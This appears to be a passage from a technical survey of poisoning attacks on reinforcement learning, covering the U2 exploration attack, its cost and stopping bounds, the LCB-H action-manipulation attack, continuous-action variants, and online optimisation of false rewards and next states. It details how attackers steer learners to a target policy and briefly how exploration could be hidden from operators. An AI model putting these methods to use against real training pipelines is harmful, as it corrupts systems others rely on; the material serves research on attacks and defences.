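$$\frac{g^2}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{0.02\,\big(\log\frac{\delta}{4\beta}\big)^2}{\log\frac{8}{\delta}+1.34\log\frac{\delta}{4\beta}}$$

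where g is the smallest share of time that any policy taking action a in state s spends in s. For staying in A, g is 0.5 and the formula guarantees about 32 tries. If the learner is ten times as accurate, it guarantees about 3,200. A better learner has to detect smaller differences, so it collects more data for the attacker.

The formula greatly understates how much a learner would normally explore. Telling a 52% coin from a 48% coin with one error in a thousand takes about 6,000 flips, while the formula gives 32. The guarantee is also weak for states the learner can avoid. A policy that moves in A and stays in B spends only 5% of its time in A, so g for moving in A is 0.05. The guaranteed number of tries is then 100 times smaller, or less than one.

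The exploration result is also useful outside security. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) introduced UCBZero, an algorithm that explores an environment before any task is specified and can later find good policies for many tasks. The paper left open whether other no-regret algorithms could do the same. The U2 proof shows that they can if they are given coin flips as rewards.

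### A reduction that is safe in every plausible environment

After each learner finishes, the attacker estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state. If it has N observations of a state-action pair, the true average reward should lie within u/√N of the estimate. The true transition probabilities should differ from the estimated ones by a total of at most w/√N. The two constants are

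$$u=\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log\frac{2SAL}{p}},\qquad w=\sqrt{2\log\frac{2SAL}{p}+2S\log 2}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, σ (sigma) is the noise level and p is a failure probability that the attacker chooses. With two states, two actions, 1,000 learners, a noise level of 1 and p at 0.05, u is about 4.90 and w about 5.17. After 10,000 observations, the attacker knows each average reward to within 0.049.

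An attacker who knew the environment would use the reduction formula from the previous section. The U2 attacker puts the most pessimistic plausible value into each part of that formula:

$$\hat\Delta(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ Q_{\text{high}}(s,a)-V_{\text{low}}(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\right\}$$

Q_high is the highest plausible value of departing from the target policy once, V_low is the lowest plausible value of following it, and μ_low is the lowest plausible share of time that the neighbouring policy spends in s. The attacker computes these bounds by robust policy evaluation, a standard method that repeatedly updates each state's value using the least favourable plausible rewards and transitions. Reductions larger than necessary also work, so the attack succeeds with the required margin ε if the true environment is among the plausible ones.

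In the two-state example, where the target policy is to move, the attacker must reduce the reward for staying by about 1.1 to achieve a margin of 0.1. With 10,000 observations of each state-action pair, it will subtract about 2.1 even if its estimates are exactly right, because staying could be worth more, and moving less, than the data suggest. The attack works, but it changes the reward by nearly twice as much as necessary each time a learner stays.

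### The price of exploring and the price of attacking

Let k₀ be an upper limit on the number of learners used for exploration, and D(T) an upper limit on how often each later learner departs from the target policy. Let Δ* be the reductions that an attacker who knew the environment would use, and m the largest excess over them that the U2 attacker will accept. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p,

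$$\text{average cost}\ \le\ \frac{k_0}{L}\left(\|R\|_\infty+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{2k_0T}{p}}+1+\lambda\right)+\big(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\frac{D(T)}{T}$$

The first term is the cost of exploration. It multiplies the share of learners that the attacker uses to explore by a limit on the cost of each exploration step. That limit accounts for the largest average reward, the noise, the coin flip and λ. Since k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, the share shrinks as the queue gets longer. The attacker checks its data only after a learner finishes, so at least one learner receives coin flips for its whole run, and longer training does not remove this cost.

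The second term is the size of the attacker's changes. It is almost the same as for an attacker with full knowledge, except that each departure can require up to m more. Both tend to zero as T grows.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, work out the total cost for L learners that each train for T steps and whose regret grows as √T. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, exploration adds T log L and the attack adds L√T. With 1,000 learners, exploration is the larger part once each learner trains for more than about 21,000 steps. The threshold is probably much lower in practice, because the constants in the exploration term are very large. With only one learner, U2 spends the whole run exploring and never attacks.

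### When to stop exploring

The attacker stops when it can be sure that no reduction is more than m larger than necessary. Let N_min be the number of observations of the least-visited pair, and R̂ the widest plausible range of rewards. Exploration ends when, for every non-target action,

$$2\hat e+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}+e_\mu}\ \le\ m,\qquad \hat e=\frac{2u+2\gamma \hat R\, w}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N_{\min}}}$$

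Here ê bounds the error in the values, and e_μ bounds the error in the time shares. e_μ also shrinks at the rate 1/√N_min. The attacker can calculate all of this from what it has recorded.

Li, Zhang and Wu write that it is hard to establish when to switch from exploring to attacking, and they call U2 heuristic. Both criticisms overlook the explicit stopping rule, which comes with a proof. A better objection is that the attacker has to choose m before it knows how long exploration will take. Lowering m reduces the attack cost but lengthens exploration, and the best compromise depends on the unexplored environment. The rule also makes the attacker explore for far longer than necessary, as a small example shows.

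### Ten billion observations

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the rule will be satisfied after at most N₀ observations of each state-action pair. N₀ is the largest of three expressions, and the one that usually matters in small problems is

$$\left(\frac{8u+16\gamma R_{\text{range}}\,w}{(1-\gamma)^2\,m}\right)^2$$

An example environment has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, 1,000 learners, p at 0.05, a noise level of 1, rewards with a range of 1, and m at 0.1. The numerator is 8 × 4.90 + 14.4 × 5.17, or about 113.6, and the denominator is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The ratio is about 113,600, and its square is 1.3 × 10¹⁰. The attacker may therefore need about 13 billion observations of each state-action pair, even though there are only four pairs.

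Another of the three expressions depends on the margin and on the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If the margin is 0.1 and that share is below about 7%, this expression is the largest of the three. In the two-state example, the share is 5%, which raises N₀ to about 50 billion.

The limit on the number of learners is also very high. If β is 0.001, the theorem guarantees that exploration will end within the first 500 of the 1,000 learners only if each learner comes within 0.0000004 of the best possible score, on a scale where earning 1 point at every step scores 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a queue of 1,000 learners that train for a realistic time.

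These figures are upper limits, so a finite amount of data is always enough, and an attacker may need less. Making m ten times smaller multiplies the limit by 100. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 11,000, because the proof allows for estimation errors that build up over all the future steps the learner takes into account.

The two-state example shows roughly how much of this is slack. U2's own rule would be satisfied after about 1.5 billion observations of each pair, which is still enormous. The rule uses a general formula for ê that assumes errors in rewards and transitions do as much harm as possible. But in this example, errors in the transition probabilities hardly matter, because both states are worth the same under the target policy.

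An attacker could instead calculate the largest and smallest reductions that the confidence sets allow, and stop when they differ by less than 0.1. By a rough calculation, that takes about 4 million observations of each pair. This is still more than necessary, because the highest value of staying and the lowest value of moving come from different environments, and only one of those can be real. If all the values must come from the same environment, the number falls to about 40,000. Calculating the reductions this way is easy for two states but could be much harder in a large environment.

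| When the two-state attacker stops | Observations of each pair |
|---|---|
| Proven upper limit, N₀ | about 50 billion |
| U2's stopping rule | about 1.5 billion |
| Largest and smallest plausible reductions agree | about 4 million |
| The same, with all values from one environment | about 40,000 |

### Could the attacker skip exploration?

Exploration lets the attacker change the rewards less, but the attack often works without it. Suppose the attacker in the two-state example knows only that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that both starting states are equally likely. Departing from the target policy can gain the learner at most 10 points. Every policy spends at least 5% of its time in each state, so a margin of 0.1 adds at most 0.1/0.05 = 2 points. Subtracting 12 points for every departure therefore works in any such environment, without any observations.

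With full knowledge, the attacker would subtract about 1.1 points per departure, nearly 11 fewer than without exploring. But under U2's rule, the learners would have to explore for at least 6 billion steps, and replacing the real rewards with coin flips would change them by at least half a point per step on average. Leaving λ aside, exploring would reduce the total change to the rewards only if the later learners departed more than about 275 million times in total. With the 4-million test, the figure would be about 700,000.

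Rangi and colleagues use a similar idea to attack a single learner. Their attacker estimates rewards during the attack and never estimates the dynamics. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces the reward with

$$\text{lowest plausible reward of the target action}-\varepsilon-(\text{steps left})\times(\text{widest plausible range})$$

Suppose the target action earns at least 0.4, ε is 0.1, five steps remain in the episode and average rewards range from 0 to 1. The learner then receives 0.4 − 0.1 − 5 = −4.7 for taking an unwanted action. Even if that action leads to the best possible future and the target action leads to the worst, the learner does worse by taking the unwanted action. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know where either action leads.

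If a learner's regret grows as √T, the total change to the rewards also grows roughly as √T. Rangi and colleagues point out that an attacker could repeat this on each of L learners with a total change of about L√T, and so avoid the T log L that U2 needs for exploration. This comparison leaves out the size of each change, which grows with episode length. In long episodes the learner would receive very large penalties, while U2's reductions are close to the smallest that work. Their attacker must also know the noise level and a limit on the size of the average rewards.

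The attacker in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) estimates nothing about the environment. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner departs from the target action or, if actions are continuous, an amount proportional to the distance from that action. The attacker has to guess the size of this penalty, and if it guesses too low, the target policy may not become the best one.

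### How realistic are the assumptions?

U2 depends most on having many separate learners. A company that trains a new assistant for each user might provide them, but the shopping site in the previous section's example probably runs one ranking system that never restarts from scratch. The learners also have to learn in the same environment, so data from one group of users may mislead the attacker about another.

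The theorem requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. This holds if episodes can start in any state, but the guaranteed probability may be tiny. With 100 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.9, it is a thousandth. If there are also four actions, the margin and m are both 0.1, and the other settings are as before, N₀ rises to about 2 × 10¹⁸. If episodes always start in the same state, a policy may never visit some states. For example, a vacuum cleaner that starts with a low battery and always cleans never reaches a full battery, so the theorem does not apply to it.

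The attacker also keeps a separate record for every action in every state, so U2 is limited to small environments, like Ma and colleagues' attack on tabular learners. The U2 attacker runs robust policy evaluation about once for each state-action pair. Xu, Zeng and Singh object that attacks such as U2 can take as much computation as the learner's own training, or more (*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

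The proof about exploration relies on the learner's guarantee in the two alternative environments, which never occur. A learner without a general guarantee, as is usual for deep learners, might work well on its intended task but settle on one action early and give the attacker little data.

Finally, U2 assumes that the attacker can set rewards freely. In the attack phase, a limit on rewards could prevent U2 from lowering them as much as it needs to. In the exploration phase, U2 replaces every reward, which could be hard to hide. An operator could detect this by testing the first few learners, which would have learned nothing about their task, or by comparing average rewards across actions, which would show no differences. The cost formula does not include the risk of discovery.

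An attacker who has watched other learners train normally can skip the coin flips and calculate the reductions from those records. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a cost limit here too, but it depends on how often those learners visited the least-visited pair. Efficient learners soon stop taking actions that seem bad, so their records may contain few examples of the actions in a deliberately harmful target policy.

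### Exploring with a single learner

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues adapt the two-phase idea to a single learner in the linear environments they study. In the first phase, their attacker changes the rewards so that the target policy looks best, and collects data as the learner tries to follow that policy, rather than making the learner explore everything. In the second phase, it uses the data to design a penalty for non-target actions, as in the earlier attacks.

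The first stage is expensive because the attacker also changes the rewards for target actions. But if the stage is too short, the attacker's estimates are poor. If training lasts T episodes and the first stage lasts T₁, the cost grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{T\,T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}$$

The best compromise is to set T₁ to about √T, which gives a total cost of about T^(3/4). With 100 million episodes, the first stage would last about 10,000 episodes and the total cost would be on the order of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rangi and colleagues' attack has a lower cost, roughly √T, but its penalties can be very large, while the false rewards here stay between 0 and 1.

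The theorem holds only if the learner is of a particular type, similar to UCRL, and stays within a set of states that the attacker specified. It also assumes that the first stage succeeds and that a suitable penalty exists. If either of these two assumptions fails, the algorithm reports that the target is not attackable, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues explain that a different attack might still work.

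### A tested attack on repeated learners

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) also presents an attack on unknown learners in an unknown environment, and tests it in simulation. The attacker changes physical properties of the environment, such as gravity or friction, but not the rewards. It learns how to attack by trial and error over many training runs, and the learner starts again in each run, so the attacker also needs something like U2's queue.

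The attacker trains a neural network to compress the learner's recent behaviour into a short list of numbers. To make those numbers informative, it trains two other networks to predict the learner's next action and the environment's next state from them. It compresses examples of the desired behaviour in the same way, then learns which environment changes bring the two lists closer together. In a grid-world navigation task, Xu and colleagues found that this worked about as well as an earlier attack that knew the environment. They also tested it on a deep learner in a continuous control task. Unlike U2, this attack has no guarantee that it will succeed or that the changes it makes will get smaller as the number of learners grows.

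## How can an attacker who only replaces actions learn which replacements work?

An attacker who replaces the learner's actions can experiment on the environment directly, by carrying out any action and observing the result. The U2 attacker, by contrast, had to give learners coin-flip rewards to get them to try every action. An attacker who only replaces actions cannot invent rewards or next states, so it has to find real outcomes bad enough to make the learner avoid every action except the target. Liu and Lai's LCB-H attack searches for those outcomes while a single learner trains.

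### Real outcomes under the wrong label

In Liu and Lai's setting, the learner acts in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step the attacker sees the state and the learner's chosen action, and may send the environment a different action from the same set. As in all action poisoning, the environment responds normally to the action it receives, but the learner attributes the outcome to the action it chose.

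Suppose the vacuum cleaner from earlier sections has a third action, waiting, which earns nothing and leaves the battery as it is. When the battery is low and the cleaner chooses to dock, the attacker makes it wait instead. The battery stays low, so after enough repetitions the cleaner wrongly learns that docking does not charge it.

Sun and colleagues call this manipulation executor poisoning. In their example, a self-driving car tries to steer 90 degrees to the left, but an attacker adds a little force to the wheel and turns it 100 degrees. They note that an attacker could create the same false record by letting the real action through and then changing its label in the learner's memory. They set that version aside because a learner can easily defend against it, presumably by checking the record against the action it chose.

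The attack cost is the number of actions the attacker replaces. Liu and Lai also count the steps on which the learner chooses a non-target action, and they want both totals to grow more slowly than the length of training.

### Why swapping two actions is expensive

An attacker who knows the environment could swap the best action and the target action whenever the learner chooses either. In the two-state example, staying earns 1 point, moving earns nothing, and the attacker wants the learner always to move. The attacker makes the learner stay when it chooses to move and move when it chooses to stay. Moving now appears to earn 1 point, so the learner adopts the target policy.

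But the attacker then has to intervene at every step, as when swapping the rewards of an online learner. The attack also does the learner no harm, because whenever the learner chooses the target action, the attacker carries out the best action instead.

### Making every other action look worse

The attacker needs to interfere much less if it leaves target actions alone, as Rakhsha and colleagues' reward attack does. When the learner chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the worst one available, which is the action with the lowest Q-value under the target policy. Liu and Lai prove, by working backwards from the last step of the episode, that this makes the target policy the best one the learner can find.

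Suppose the attacker wants the vacuum cleaner to always clean, five steps remain, the battery is low and rewards are not discounted. Cleaning throughout earns 5 points. Docking once and then cleaning earns 0 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 points, while waiting once and then cleaning earns 4. By replacing docking with waiting, the attacker makes docking look worth 4 points instead of 9.

Liu and Lai also consider a milder version. After a departure, the attacker substitutes the worst action with probability α and the target action the rest of the time. If Q† and V† are values under the target policy, every non-target action a appears to be worth

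$$(1-\alpha)\,V^{\dagger}(s)+\alpha\min_{a'}Q^{\dagger}(s,a')\;=\;V^{\dagger}(s)-\alpha\,\Delta(s)$$

where Δ(s) is the gap between the target action and the worst action. With α at 0.1, docking would look worth 4.9 points, only slightly less than cleaning.

Each departure adds at least α times the smallest gap to the learner's expected regret. If the regret is at most R(T) after T steps, then

$$\text{expected departures}\ \le\ \frac{R(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}$$

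where Δ_min is the smallest gap in any state at any step. With a regret of 1,000 and a smallest gap of 0.5, the limit is 2,000 departures when α is 1 and 20,000 when α is 0.1. The attack cost cannot exceed the number of departures, because the attacker never replaces a target action. An attacker who knows the environment should therefore always substitute the worst action.

### Finding the worst option in a single state

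An attacker who does not know the environment has to find the worst action by trial and error. Liu and Lai (2020) first solved this problem for bandits in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*. Unlike the learner, their attacker knows which arm each reward came from, so it can estimate each arm's true average reward. The learner's averages mix rewards from several arms.

For each arm, the attacker computes a lower confidence bound, which is the arm's estimated average reward minus an allowance for uncertainty. When the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker substitutes the arm with the lowest bound. Against the UCB algorithm, the number of replacements grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation with ten arms and 10 million rounds, the learner mostly pulled a target arm whose average reward was 0.2, although the best arm averaged 1.0. Only one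 arm, which averaged 0.1, was worse than the target.

### From one state to many

With several states, an action's value also depends on what happens later. The attacker needs to know what an action would earn if the learner followed the target policy for the rest of the episode, but a learner that has not yet adopted that policy rarely does. If the attacker also replaced every action that departs from the target policy with a bad one, it would learn even less about the target policy from the later rewards.

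LCB-H therefore uses most departures to carry out the target policy:

1. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker passes it on.
2. If the learner chooses another action, the attacker substitutes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H.
3. With the remaining probability of 1/H, the attacker substitutes the non-target action with the lowest lower confidence bound. Untried actions come first.
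4. After the episode, the attacker uses the recorded rewards to update its estimates for the actions it carried out.

If episodes have ten steps and the learner departs at every step, the attacker on average carries out the target action nine times and another action once.

### Why the probability is 1/H

The attacker estimates an action's value by importance sampling, a method for reweighting records collected under one policy so that they give the right average for another. If N is the number of times the attacker has carried out the action in a given state at a given step, the estimate is

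$$\hat Q^{\dagger}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i+\rho_i\,G_i\right)$$

where r_i is the immediate reward, G_i is the total reward in the rest of that episode and ρ_i (rho) is a weight. The weight is the product of one factor for each later step:

- 1 if the learner chose the target action itself
- H/(H − 1) if the attacker substituted the target action
- 0 if the attacker substituted a different action

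Suppose an episode has ten steps, the attacker tests an action on the first, and the learner departs from the target policy on the other nine. The attacker replaces all nine departures with target actions with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The later rewards then get a weight of (10/9)⁹, or about 2.58, and in the other 61% of episodes they get a weight of 0. The estimate is right on average because the average weight is 0.39 × 2.58, or about 1.

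If the attacker substituted the target action only half the time, one such episode in 512 would count, with a weight of 512. The estimate would be right on average, but it would vary widely until the attacker had a very large number of records. If the attacker never substituted the target action, it could not learn from these episodes what the target policy earns. With a probability of 1/H, the weight stays below e, about 2.72, however long the episodes are.

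But this stability weakens the attack, because each departure now looks worse than the target action by only 1/H of the gap. In ten-step episodes, the limit on the number of departures is ten times higher than for an attacker who knows the worst action and always substitutes it.

### Trying uncertain actions without wasting attacks

At step h, the lower confidence bound for an action is

$$L=\hat Q^{\dagger}-\big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N}}$$

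where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps and p is a failure parameter that the attacker chooses. The allowance for uncertainty is larger early in the episode, when more rewards are still to come, and shrinks as N grows. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to which the H in the attack's name refers.

An action can have a low bound because it is bad for the learner or because the attacker knows little about it, and either is a reason for the attacker to try it. For example, suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 billion steps, and p is 0.01. On the last step of an episode, one action has an estimated value of 0.3 after 10,000 trials, so its bound is about 0.22. Another has an estimate of 0.5 after 400 trials, so its bound is about 0.10. The attacker tries the second action, although it looks better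 for the learner. If its estimate stays at 0.5, its bound rises above 0.22 after about 820 trials in total, and the attacker goes back to the first action.

The attacker runs these trials only when the learner departs from the target policy. It may never learn much about states the learner seldom visits, but it rarely needs to replace an action there. U2, by contrast, has to gather enough data on every action in every state before it attacks.

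### How the cost grows

Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p, the attack cost and the number of departures are both at most

$$\frac{H\left(R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\log(1/p)\,R(T)}\right)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

R(T) is a limit on the learner's dynamic regret, a stricter measure for environments that change. The first term accounts for steering the learner, and resembles the limit for an attacker who knows the environment and sets α = 1/H.

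The second term comes from finding the worst actions. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step. Estimating the value of each closely enough takes a number of trials proportional to H²/Δ_min², ignoring a logarithmic factor. The attacker makes a trial on only one departure in H, which adds another factor of H. Multiplying the three factors gives SAH⁴/Δ_min². For a fixed environment, this term grows only with the logarithm of T. If the learner's dynamic regret also grows logarithmically, so does the sum of the two terms.

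### Ten billion simulated steps

Liu and Lai tested LCB-H on a ring of ten states with five actions: stay, or move one or two places left or right. Each action worked as intended with a random probability between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise sent the learner to one of the five nearest states, including its current one. Rewards were 0 or 1, and each action's average reward in each state was 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8. Liu and Lai chose the target policy at random after ruling out the worst actions.

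The attacks targeted three learners, UCB-H, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH, which explore in much the same way as UCB. Each learner trained for a billion episodes of ten steps, and one run took about 20 hours on a processor core. At one action per second in the real world, the same training would take more than 300 years.

Against all three learners, the cost and the number of departures grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. LCB-H did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the environment and also used an α of 1/H. This comparison shows how much the attacker loses by having to find the worst actions. It doesn't show how much the attacker loses by substituting them only a tenth of the time, because Liu and Lai did not plot the stronger attack that always uses the worst action.

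In a second test, on a four-by-four grid with obstacles, the best policy used a shortcut that earned a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the learner to reach the goal quickly without taking the shortcut. The results were similar. The theorem does not strictly cover this environment, because all four actions at the goal earn the same reward and return the learner to the start, so the smallest gap is zero.

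### The guarantee and the measured cost

The logarithmic growth is encouraging for an attacker, but the theorem gives no useful limit on the cost of the first experiment. With 10 states, 5 actions, ten-step episodes, 10 billion steps and p at 0.01, the exploration term is

$$\frac{307\times 50\times 10^4\times 32.2}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\ \approx\ \frac{4.9\times10^9}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

An attacker cannot replace more than 10 billion actions in 10 billion steps, so the exploration term is uninformative when it exceeds 10 billion, which happens when the smallest gap is below about 0.7. In this environment the smallest gap is at most 0.6, so the term is at least 13.7 billion. The limit of 0.6 comes from the last step of an episode, where there are no later rewards and the gap is the difference between two average rewards, at most 0.8 − 0.2. If the smallest gap is 0.15, the distance between neighbouring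 reward levels, the term is about 220 billion.

The attacker replaced far fewer actions in Liu and Lai's experiments. Their plots show totals below 200 million for UCB-H, 150 million for UCB-B and 60 million for UCBVI-CH, or at most 2%, 1.5% and 0.6% of all actions. Even with the largest possible gap, the exploration term is at least 68 times the measured total.

The theorem still shows how the cost grows. With a smallest gap of 0.15, the exploration term would fall below the total number of steps after about 240 billion steps, then become a shrinking share of that total. Liu and Lai suggest that sharper inequalities could reduce the bound. The bound is also loose because it treats every combination of state, action and step as if it had the smallest gap.

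### Which targets are possible

LCB-H works only if the target action is better than the worst action in every state at every step, assuming that the learner follows the target policy afterwards. It therefore fails if the target policy chooses the worst action in even one state, however good the policy is elsewhere. This condition is much stricter than Liu and Lai's summary of it, which is that the target must not be the worst policy.

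The ring environment has 100 combinations of state and step. An attacker who picked one of the five actions at random for each combination would avoid the worst action every time with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about once in 5 billion attempts. Liu and Lai avoided this by ruling out the worst actions beforehand. An attacker who doesn't know the environment could not do so, and might find out only during the attack that the target was unsuitable.

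LCB-H cannot change the best policy in an environment with only two actions. If the target action beats the worst action in every state, it beats the only alternative, so the target policy is already the best one. This is why the vacuum cleaner example needed a third action. In the two-state example, moving is the worst action in both states, so the attacker would have to swap actions at every step.

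Liu and Lai proved a related limit for bandits. If the number of replaced actions grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds T, a UCB learner must pull arms other than the worst one at least about T^x times, where x is a small positive number that depends on the number of arms. In principle, an attacker who targets the worst arm therefore can't keep pulls of other arms to a logarithmic number, as it can with other targets. But with ten arms, x is below 0.0141, and T^x overtakes the logarithm of T only after about 10¹⁸⁷ rounds, ignoring constants, so the limit would make no difference to a real attack.

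Rangi and colleagues show that some targets are impossible for an attacker who replaces only non-target actions. If the attacker can also falsify rewards, it doesn't need to search for bad actions. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker can replace it with the target action and report a reward of zero. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines action and reward poisoning to attack several learners at once.

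### An environment that seems to change

While LCB-H is still searching, it substitutes different actions for the same choice in different episodes, so the environment seems to change from the learner's point of view. Suppose the attacker has not yet discovered that docking is good for the vacuum cleaner, and tests docking whenever it isn't substituting cleaning. With five steps left, a departure then looks worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 points, more than the 5 points for cleaning, so for a while the attack encourages the behaviour it is meant to stop.

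A learner's guarantee for a fixed environment may not hold in one that changes. The general theorem therefore assumes a limit on the learner's dynamic regret, which compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode rather than with a single policy throughout. The attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm, but the theorem applies only if that algorithm adapts well to change.

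UCB-H was designed for a fixed environment, so Liu and Lai analysed it separately and proved that the attack cost still grows logarithmically. Its bound is even looser, with a factor of H¹⁰, which is 10 billion for ten-step episodes. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound's largest term is at least 1,600 times the total number of steps when the experiment's other values are used.

### Actions that cannot be listed

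LCB-H keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state at every step, so it needs finite lists of actions, states and steps. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. The attacker accepts any action within a chosen distance of the target action. To learn which replacements work, the attacker divides the state space into regions and arranges the possible replacement actions in a tree.

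At first, each branch of the tree covers half of the action space. The attacker follows the branches with the lowest confidence bounds and carries out one action from the range it reaches. Once it has tried that action often enough that the width of the range matters more than the noise in the estimate, it splits the range in two. The tree therefore becomes finest around the worst actions.

The amount of exploration the attacker needs no longer grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. With the settings Luo and colleagues used, their bound on it grows roughly as the cube root of that number when actions have one dimension, the square root when they have two, and the 0.71 power when they have five.

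Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, Luo and colleagues' attacker also replaces its action with the one that seems worst, instead of usually substituting the target action. If the learner departs again later in the episode, the attacker gives the later rewards a weight of zero, without increasing any other record's weight to compensate. Its estimates therefore seem too low until the learner mostly follows the target policy, although the proof treats them as correct on average. The attacker may still rank the actions correctly, since the error affects all of them.

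They tested the attack on three deep learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and TD3). The tasks were to move a slider along a rail, drive a vehicle towards the centre of a square, and do the same in five dimensions. The table gives the share of test steps on which the learner's action was close enough to the target action after the longer of two training runs.

| Task | Learner | Attacker knows the environment | Attacker does not know it |
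|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | DDPG | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider | PPO | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | DDPG | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | TD3 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | DDPG | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | TD3 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

In five dimensions, a ball of the permitted size fills only about 0.5% of the action space, so even a match rate of 64.6% is far above chance. In the two-dimensional task, the attacker had to replace fewer actions against TD3 than against DDPG. Luo and colleagues think this is because TD3 copes better with a changing environment, which fits the theory.

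The five-dimensional result for TD3 probably depended little on a careful search for the worst actions. The attacker divided the states into 59,049 regions and treated each of the ten steps separately, which gives 590,490 combinations. Training lasted a million steps, so the learner visited each combination less than twice on average. The attacker could not have learned much about most of them, which suggests that many different replacements were bad enough to steer the learner.

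## Can the attack be optimised while the learner is training?

An attacker can optimise its attack while the learner is training, at least in small simulated environments. It can begin with a poor plan and improve it each time the learner acts. Li and colleagues do this with a version of Ma and colleagues' optimisation problem that uses samples in place of known dynamics. Other researchers treat the attack as a decision problem and train a reinforcement learning algorithm to solve it. An attacker trained this way may need to practise on hundreds of learners first, whereas Li and colleagues' method can be used on its first victim without this practice.

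### False rewards and false next states

The attacker in Li and colleagues' setting intercepts each record on its way to the learner. It sees the state, action, true reward and true next state, and may replace the reward and next state. It knows the discount factor and which next states can follow each action, but not the transition probabilities or the learner's algorithm.

For every state-action pair, the attacker keeps a false reward r̄ and a probability δ (delta). With probability δ, it discards the true next state and reports one drawn at random from the possible next states. If there are n of these, the learner appears to face the transition probabilities

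$$\bar P(x\mid s,a)=(1-\delta)\,P(x\mid s,a)+\frac{\delta}{n}$$

for each possible next state x. The attacker never reports an impossible next state, which would be easy to notice.

This gives the attacker little control over the dynamics. The vacuum cleaner's environment is deterministic, so each action has only one possible next state and the attacker can change only the rewards. In Li and colleagues' test maze, a move succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. If those are the only two outcomes, the attacker can raise the apparent success rate to at most 50% and cannot lower it.

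### Paying for a missed margin

Ma and colleagues' problem is convex because the estimated dynamics are constants. Here the attacker also chooses δ, which multiplies the Q-values in the Bellman equation, so the problem is no longer convex and a search may return a suboptimal attack.

Li and colleagues' attacker looks for false rewards, replacement probabilities and Q-values Q̄ that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{s,a}(\bar r-r)^2+\frac{w}{2}\sum_{s,a}\delta^2+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,\,a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}\max\{0,\ \bar Q(s,a)+\varepsilon-\bar Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\}^2$$

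The weight w sets how heavily the attacker counts changes to next states relative to changes to rewards. The last sum penalises the attacker if the target action fails to win by a margin of ε, instead of strictly requiring that margin, and ρ (rho) sets the size of the penalty.

In the two-state example with a required margin of 1, the target action initially falls 2 short of that margin in each state. If ρ is 1, the attacker accepts a margin of only 0.33, because a larger one would increase the objective more through reward changes than it would reduce it through penalties. The margin is 0.90 when ρ is 10 and 0.99 when ρ is 100. Li and colleagues raise ρ gradually during the attack so that the shortfall shrinks towards zero.

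### Why one next state is not enough

The attacker's Q-values must also satisfy the Bellman equation for the false rewards and the apparent dynamics. The squared difference between the two sides of the equation could serve as another penalty, but it is hard to estimate because one side contains an average over next states and the attacker sees only one next state at a time.

Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Without discounting, the action is worth 5. If the attacker estimates this value correctly, the true error is zero. But the error calculated from a single next state is either 5 or −5, so its square is always 25. The attacker could reduce this penalty only by making the two next states equally valuable, which the Bellman equation does not require.

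The attacker could solve the problem by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying the two errors. The product is 25 half the time and −25 the other half, so it averages to zero, the correct value. The need for a second sample is called the double-sampling problem. An environment normally produces only one next state each time an action is taken, and Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a simulator that can return to the same state and repeat the action.

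### Two levels instead of a squared error

Li and colleagues avoid the second sample by splitting the problem into two levels. In the lower level, the attacker holds the Q-values and replacement probabilities fixed and finds the false reward that minimises the squared Bellman error. This reward is the Q-value minus the discounted average value of the next state, the same formula Ma and colleagues use to convert Q-values into rewards. In the upper level, the attacker chooses the Q-values and replacement probabilities that minimise the objective above.

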